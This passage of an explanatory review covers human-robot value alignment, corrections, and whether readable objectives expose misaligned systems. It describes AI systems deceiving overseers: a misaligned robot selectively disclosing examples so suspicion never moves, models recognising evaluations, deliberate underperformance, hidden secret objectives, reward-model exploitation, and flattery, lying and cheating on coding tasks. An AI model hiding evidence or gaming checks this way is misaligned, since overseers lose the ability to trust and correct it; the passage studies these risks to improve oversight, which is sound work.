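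People mostly reported concentrating on the feature named in the explanation, and they let the others vary more, but their average distance from the named object hardly changed. The statement "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" does not identify the robot's error, and people understood it in two ways. Some kept as far from the laptop as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before. A rollout would have shown the actual error, and some participants liked having a concrete path that they could correct. The two methods might work better together.

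The experiment did not test how people respond to a wrong explanation, because the researchers chose the feature that each explanation named and always chose the right one. It also did not test whether the robot could tell a feature that a person had neglected from one they did not care about, because participants knew that all four features mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

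The robot also needs the right features. If distance to the laptop were missing from its list, it could neither measure the variation nor name the problem. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) says that part of its biggest assumption is that the person and robot share features. It points to methods that let a robot detect when its features cannot explain what a person is doing and ask for input about the missing feature.

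### Explaining a proposal

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can improve what robots learn. Its experiment is a computer game in which a person commands three robot scouts as they cross an unknown map. The scouts have four possible aims: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The commander knows the percentage weight of each aim, while the scouts start by assuming 25 percent each. In every round, each scout proposes a route, and the commander can only accept or reject it.

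When the commander replies, the scouts assume that an accepted route fits the commander's values better than a rejected one. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, so they compare the reply with the others the commander could have given. If accepting all three routes would have moved their estimate of the commander's values toward exploration and the commander rejected one, they infer that that shift would have been a mistake. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had set out the theory behind this exchange, in which people choose actions for what a robot will learn from them and the robot interprets those actions accordingly.

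Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three versions of the game and analyzed data from 45 students in each. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a brief reason, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. The third saw the drawbacks as well as the benefits, and how the scouts' values had changed. The learning method was the same in every group.

The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four aims with the true ranking, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, this means that 60, 70 and 75 percent of pairs of aims were in the right order. Both kinds of explanation did better than proposals alone, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

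In the second half of the game, people who saw full explanations estimated the scouts' current values significantly more accurately than either of the other groups. People who saw only proposals became no more accurate as the game went on, even though they watched the scouts throughout.

This complicates the simple account of the loop, because if people gave better corrections when they understood the scouts' estimate, those who understood it best should have taught the scouts the most. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that their replies were too coarse to reflect it, since three yes-or-no answers allow only eight combinations. Another possibility is that the brief explanations mainly helped people judge the routes. A commander who learns that a route saves time can sensibly accept or reject it without knowing how much the scouts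 value time. Games with the full version also took longer, averaging 32 minutes, compared with about 21 with proposals alone and 22.5 with brief explanations.

The robots' estimates improved, but people's trust in the robots did not differ significantly among the groups. The scouts always reached their destination, which may have made them seem trustworthy in every group. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better estimates also led to better performance, and left that to later work.

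### Corrections while the robot is moving

A person can also correct a robot by taking hold of its arm partway through a task. Legible motion should help people step in sooner by showing them earlier that the arm is heading for the wrong place. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, from January 2025, tested this with 60 people. Each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to place colored shapes in matching holes. The arm was on course to succeed in either 75 or 25 percent of trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

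The researchers found no evidence that legible motion made corrections earlier or more accurate. With the competent robot, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the incompetent robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. When people stepped in, the arm had usually covered at least 84 percent of its path. Half of the failures were near misses beside the right hole, and exaggerating the motion to distinguish one hole from another may not help people much in spotting those. Each of the six groups had only ten people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

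The robot's competence mattered more. People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. They also interrupted it more often when it was about to succeed, in 9.8 percent of such trials compared with 2.0 percent for the incompetent robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

They also report that people failed to correct 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8 percent of the competent one's. These figures were almost certainly switched with those for the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. The paper gives that share as 4.1 percent for the incompetent robot and 7.1 percent for the competent one. The competent robot was on course to fail in 16 trials per person. If people had missed 2.8 percent of those, failures would make up about 1 percent of its uncorrected trials, not 7.1 percent. Switching the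 two sets of figures back makes them consistent for both robots.

People therefore left a larger share of the competent robot's failures uncorrected, 7.1 percent against 4.1 percent for the incompetent robot, as the researchers had originally predicted. The exchange also reverses their advice about silence. Many learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval, which would have been wrong in about 11 percent of the incompetent robot's uncorrected trials but only 3 percent of the competent robot's, because the competent robot failed less often. The study could not measure any effect on learning, because the robot followed a fixed program and only appeared to learn.

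In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, from June 2026, the robot updates its estimate of the person's current goal, but not of their general preferences. It uses each push on the game controller to revise how likely each object is to be the target, and its exaggerated help shows which one it has settled on. When the researchers paused the simulated task halfway, people said the robot had understood them in 38 percent of trials with ordinary help and 96 percent with moderately legible help. The study does not report whether the robot's guesses became more accurate, but it does show that people could see a guess and stop steering when it was right.

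A wrong guess about the person's target would be a much harder test of the feedback loop. Under the study's settings, the person's input initially makes up 60 percent of the combined movement, but this falls to 30 percent when the robot is 90 percent confident and close to the target it has inferred. If the person lets go, the robot takes over completely. Steering toward the other object would lower the robot's confidence and return some control to the person, but the correction would start with only half the person's initial share of control. The researchers acknowledge that assertive help could make a wrong belief harder to ignore.

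## Would readable objectives catch a misaligned one?

A misaligned objective is one that differs from what the people concerned want the system to pursue. It may cause no trouble for months and then do serious harm in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a person steering a robot arm finds out within seconds whether the robot has guessed the right box. If people could read the objective, they might find the problem before it does harm. Huang and colleagues hoped that transparent objectives would help people build trustworthy and beneficial AI systems in the long term.

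### The argument and what it needs

A test shows what a system does in the tested situations. The system's objective also determines what it will do in other situations, so people who know the objective can object to behavior before it happens.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner thinks avoiding one mud crossing is worth three extra steps, but the robot's value for this, $m$, is 6. On routes with no mud, or with a two-step detour around it, the robot does what the owner wants. A program that looks for informative examples would show the robot taking a four-step detour around a single patch. The owner would object, and could correct the robot before it took 16 extra steps to avoid three patches. The owner wouldn't have to work out that $m$ is 6, since Huang and colleagues ask only for a qualitative understanding of the robot's trade-offs.

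For this to work as a general safeguard, six things have to be true:

- The system has a stable objective.
- Whatever selects the evidence has access to that objective.
- The evidence separates the objective from the alternatives.
- People infer the objective correctly.
- They notice that it conflicts with what they want.
- The selection is honest.

The delivery robot has a stable objective that a program can read, because its designers wrote down the reward function. This is the easiest case for the argument, but the argument has problems even here.

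### A feature that never appears

Suppose the owner also cares about flower beds, and an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the robot gives them no weight. The two candidate objectives agree about everything else. After examples $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the robot is misaligned:

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n)}{P(\text{aligned} \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n)} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\xi_i \mid \text{misaligned})}{P(\xi_i \mid \text{aligned})}$$

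If no scene contains a flower bed, that feature is zero along every path, so both objectives score every path alike. Each fraction in the product is then 1, and the suspicion is still 5 percent after a thousand examples. The same happens if every possible route in a scene crosses the same number of flower beds. The examples still narrow down $m$, so the observer grows more certain about mud while learning nothing about flower beds, and could easily mistake that certainty for knowing the robot well.

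Reasoning more cleverly about the same examples doesn't help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that if two reward functions produce the same behavior under the learner's model of the agent, no learning method based on that model can tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data.

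Trained agents show the same pattern. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a game level "non-distinguishing" if the same behavior serves both the intended goal and a rival goal. For example, when the cheese in a maze is always in the corner, an agent pursuing cheese and an agent pursuing the corner take the same path. In two of the study's environments, agents from every training method did well on such levels, including agents pursuing the rival goal. That goal became apparent only on "distinguishing" levels, where the two goals require different behavior.

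### Building the scenes that would tell

Choosing better scenes can resolve some of the ambiguity, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much. Some ambiguity is permanent but harmless. For instance, doubling every weight doesn't change what the robot does. But putting a flower bed on the robot's shortest route removes the doubt about flower beds.

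Amin and Singh considered an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed set of states and see everything the agent would do in each environment. They proved that the number of environments needed to identify the agent's reward function grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision.

A tester may not even need to learn a robot's exact objective. *Value Alignment Verification* proposes a kind of driver's test that checks only whether the objective is good enough. If the robot will only ever face single patches of mud with detours of two or four steps, every $m$ between 2 and 4 produces the behavior the owner wants, so the test only has to establish that $m$ lies in that range. In the most favorable case, two specially built environments are enough to check that a robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and intended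 reward.

The favorable case assumes that the tester can build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it, and that the robot acts rationally on a single reward function. If the tester can only watch which actions the robot takes, exact verification is impossible. A robot with $m$ at exactly 2 is indifferent between the two-step detour and the mud, so it might take the detour during the test and walk through the mud the next day.

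Less ambitious tests did well in simulation. On a driving task with simulated people, the best tests separated aligned from misaligned reward functions without error, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate, which is encouraging for a first attempt but too low to certify a car.

A deeper problem with the choice of scenes is that someone has to have thought of flower beds. Amin and Singh's experimenter works with a fixed set of states, and Huang and colleagues assume that the person and the robot consider the same features. If the robot is misaligned because its designers left out flower beds, its reward function doesn't distinguish between two scenes that differ only in a flower bed. A program that selects examples using the robot's own features therefore has no basis for choosing between them. The robot in *Robots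 That Know What to Ask* has the same limit, since it can ask only about features on its list.

This favors tests that start from what people want. The owner knows about the flower beds, so a driver's test built from the owner's reward function can include them even if the robot's reward function does not.

### What people have to infer and notice

Even a perfect set of examples fails if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, people predicted the robots' paths correctly in only about 40 percent of hard tests. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, people who saw the car use only one strategy tended to expect that strategy every time.

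Learned agents may be even harder to read. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), researchers trained several agents in one environment, each with a different reward function. They showed people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which goal it was pursuing. People did better than random guessing with only one of the four kinds of explanation.

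But people are most likely to miss small errors in the weights, and small errors usually do little harm. If the owner's value for $m$ is 3 and the robot's is 3.5, the two disagree only about detours that take between 3 and 3.5 extra steps per crossing avoided. Each time, the owner loses less than half a step per crossing. So a person may know enough if they can distinguish a robot that slightly prefers to avoid mud from one that will do almost anything to avoid it.

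I think this reply works only for trade-offs that people have in mind. A robot that ignores flower beds is more than slightly wrong, and its mistakes can cost as much as the flowers are worth.

Noticing a conflict also takes more than predicting behavior. Participants in the driving study picked the path that best matched the car's style, but nobody asked them whether a car should drive that way. A passenger might correctly expect the car to cut in front of others and assume that self-driving cars have to. People similarly attributed the robot HERB's misleading reach to the mechanics of its arm. When a robot arm learning to put things away chose its questions partly to show what it had learned, the people teaching it did notice that it didn't know which cup to pick up. They had a particular preference in mind and were looking for signs of it, and a safeguard should try to put people in that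 position.

Sometimes people can't see the conflict. In the software example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The user's feedback can therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. Even unlimited feedback would be compatible with a reward function that puts an enormous value on suppressing errors. Anyone who tries to infer the assistant's objective from those logs has the flower bed problem again, this time because the logs hide the behavior, not because of which scenes were chosen.

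### Who selects the evidence

So far the selector has been trying to inform people. Now suppose the selector is the robot that ignores flower beds, and it shows people exactly what an aligned robot would show. It can do this without faking any examples. Whatever the examples are, they are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 and the suspicion stays at 5 percent.

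The imitation is harder if the objectives differ on something that people expect to see. A robot with $m$ at 6 never refuses a four-step detour around one patch, so it can't show a genuine example of refusing one, and an alert owner can ask why that example is missing. Economists have studied this kind of suspicion since the early 1980s. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces it to work by Grossman and Milgrom on "skeptical inference from silence", in which people treat missing evidence as bad news. It also cites work suggesting that people are not skeptical enough in practice.

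Skepticism helps only if people have some information that could reveal what a robot left out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who can drop observations from a large dataset but can't invent any. The sender's best strategy is to imitate the complete dataset of someone with better news and less data. Suppose an aligned robot goes around flower beds on 90 percent of trips, and a misaligned one on 45 percent. After 200 trips, the misaligned robot has gone around them 90 times and driven through them 110 times. If it reports all 90 good trips and only ten bad ones, its report matches the full record of an aligned robot that made 100 trips.

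If a robot made 200 trips but shows only 100, an owner who knows the total will see that half are missing. In Gao's model, attempts to mislead fail completely if the receiver knows how much data the sender has. A tamper-proof count of trips could therefore be more useful than another batch of examples. A simulator is better still, because people can ask for any scene and the robot can't claim to have no example of it.

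The reward function of Huang and colleagues' car covers five aspects of driving, none of which concerns what passengers believe. A separate program selects the examples people see, and it is designed only to raise their belief in the car's true reward weights. Even if the car were badly misaligned, this program would still choose examples that reveal those weights, unless the programmers built it to mislead. This protection disappears when a single learned system both acts and decides what to show. It also doesn't cover behavior that changes under observation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioral evidence alone cannot establish whether a system is aligned if the system can recognize an evaluation.

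Designers, rather than the system itself, could choose the examples. They know how they trained it and what they intended, but they may also want to release it. Even honest designers who forgot flower beds when they wrote the reward function will probably forget them again when they choose the examples.

An independent tester knows less about the system but doesn't have to trust it or share its designers' blind spots. The tester doesn't even need a theory of what might be wrong. If 2 percent of ordinary scenes have a flower bed on the robot's shortest route, 150 random scenes have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such scene. Suppose a misaligned robot always drives through the flower bed and an aligned one never does. If the robot never drives through one in the 150 scenes, an initial 5 percent suspicion that it is misaligned drops to about a quarter of one percent.

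| Who selects | Main advantage | Main weakness | A 5% suspicion after good behavior in every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system, imitating an aligned one | Can find its own closest trade-offs | Leaves out whatever would expose it | 5% |
| Designers who forgot flower beds | Know the training and the intention | Repeat their own omission | 5% |
| Independent tester, 150 random scenes | Nobody can steer the choice | Misses rare problems | About 0.25% |
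| Independent tester with flower beds on the list | Needs only one scene | Has to think of flower beds | Close to 0% |

For an honest teacher, selecting demonstrations at random is wasteful compared with choosing them carefully, as in machine teaching, but *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) suggests why people might still want random selection. In its model, a proposer offers a policy and a responder decides whether to accept it. If the responder is poor at telling good policies from harmful ones, both are better off when the proposal is picked at random. The proposer gains because a responder who expects cherry-picking may reject even a good policy. People are not very good at reading objectives, so the model may well apply to them.

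Testing on random scenes won't catch a flaw that shows up once in a million trips, and that flaw may be the one that matters most. To find such flaws, a tester needs a list of suspected ones to check. One way to get a longer list is to pay a rival team to look for the behavior that people would most object to. The literature on disclosure studies a similar arrangement, in which parties who hold evidence compete.

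### Policies without a written objective

The delivery robot plans its route using two weights in its objective. Many newer robots run on large neural networks trained on recordings of people, and the diffusion models that generate legible motion are networks of this kind. These networks don't contain a list of objective weights that a program could use to select examples.

If designers trained the network by reinforcement learning, a written reward function does exist, but the network may not pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In one, an agent learned to get through video game levels and collect a coin. On new levels it still got through skillfully but no longer went for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) showed that this can happen even when the feedback during training is correct. One of its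 agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had an expert to follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert.

If a program used the training reward to teach people about these agents, it would be teaching them what the designers had hoped for.

Amin and Singh's method would recover the real objective from the network's behavior if the network acted optimally on one reward function in every environment. A network that has learned one habit for kitchens and another for corridors does not meet this condition. A reward function fitted to its behavior would summarize what it did in the rooms where it was tested, and might be useless for predicting what it would do in a new one. People want to know a robot's objective mainly so that they can predict its behavior in situations nobody has tested.

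The best reply is that an objective can be a useful description of an agent without being written anywhere. In the maze experiments, agents that had missed the intended goal were still skilled enough to pursue the rival goal on levels where the two required different behavior. "It goes to the corner" predicts such an agent's behavior well, even in new mazes, whatever is happening inside the network. We don't know how often a simple objective describes large robot policies this well, and I wouldn't assume it does for a system trained on thousands of different tasks.

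The part of the method that doesn't need the weights still applies to learned policies. A tester can write down two or three candidate objectives, build scenes in which they call for different actions, and watch what the robot does. *Value Alignment Verification* includes tests of this kind for robots whose policy the tester can query but not inspect. In simple grid worlds, a test adapted from Brown and Niekum's teaching method was almost perfectly accurate. However, the robot can no longer use its true weights to choose the examples, and no one can guarantee that the list of candidates is complete.

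### Asking a language model about its goals

Language models have no written reward function to display either, and their objectives can change with their instructions. But unlike most robots, they can answer questions about themselves.

By default, language models predict their own behavior poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 language models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then compared the predictions with the models' measured behavior. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, practically zero. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was just as high (0.28) when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did.

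The models' predictions about themselves seem to be a general theory of how AI systems behave, put in the first person. The predictions are also biased in the models' favor. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model says "I would not". Larger models did not do detectably better, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

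Training can change this, at least if the goal is something the model can look up. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. The model answered each question once correctly and once incorrectly, and each time truthfully admitted which it had done. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The model always denied having a secret objective before the training, but afterward it almost always admitted to one and made almost no false confessions (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

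Strikingly, admitting mistakes about school facts carries over to admitting secret objectives. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, the language model's equivalent of a written reward function, so the model only had to repeat it. It reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded.

An objective that comes from training is a harder case. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known implanted behavior, and trained one small add-on that makes any version describe its own behavior. They tested it on 56 models from other research, each with a hidden behavior that its makers had trained it not to reveal. An automated investigator with the add-on and ten guesses per model identified the behavior in 59 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

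Their most relevant test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. This objective showed up as 52 behaviors. With the add-on, the model described 16 of them, up from two without it, but it never mentioned the objective that explained them all. A person reading the list would still have to infer the objective from 16 genuine examples, much as someone watching a robot's demonstrations would.

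Another approach is to train models to produce output that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller model found convincing, and people with limited time became better at judging those solutions. When the researchers trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions, people became worse at spotting the errors. As with legible motion, designers can use the method for whichever aim they choose. Checking a solution can also show people that the answer is right without showing them what objective the model is pursuing.

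More recent work applies the check to a model's reports about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to a model, alongside the usual assistant. The observer shares the assistant's network, and the researchers trained it on questions whose answers they could verify against the assistant's behavior. They then tested it on conversations in which the assistant might have flattered a user, lied or cheated on a coding task. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing gets 0.5.

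| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| A more capable model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer in the last row probably benefits from sharing the assistant's network, since the two larger models had the same training examples and did much worse. That looks like a small amount of real self-knowledge, which Blandfort and Pawar did not find in models without such training. The two studies also asked for different things, and it may be easier for a model to say what it just did in one conversation than to say how often it would do something across many. The observer reports on behavior, and nobody has yet tested it on models with a hidden objective that came from training, which is the case the safeguard is for.

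Unreliable reports can still be useful because, unlike a thousand examples without a flower bed, they can change the odds. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33 percent of the answers mentioned something like this behavior, compared with about 16 percent for misaligned models that didn't have it. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a model deliberately underperforms, one such answer raises that to about 10 percent. Further answers from the same model would add less, since they are likely to share the same errors. A 10 percent chance is too low to condemn a model, but an independent tester can use it to decide which scene to build next.
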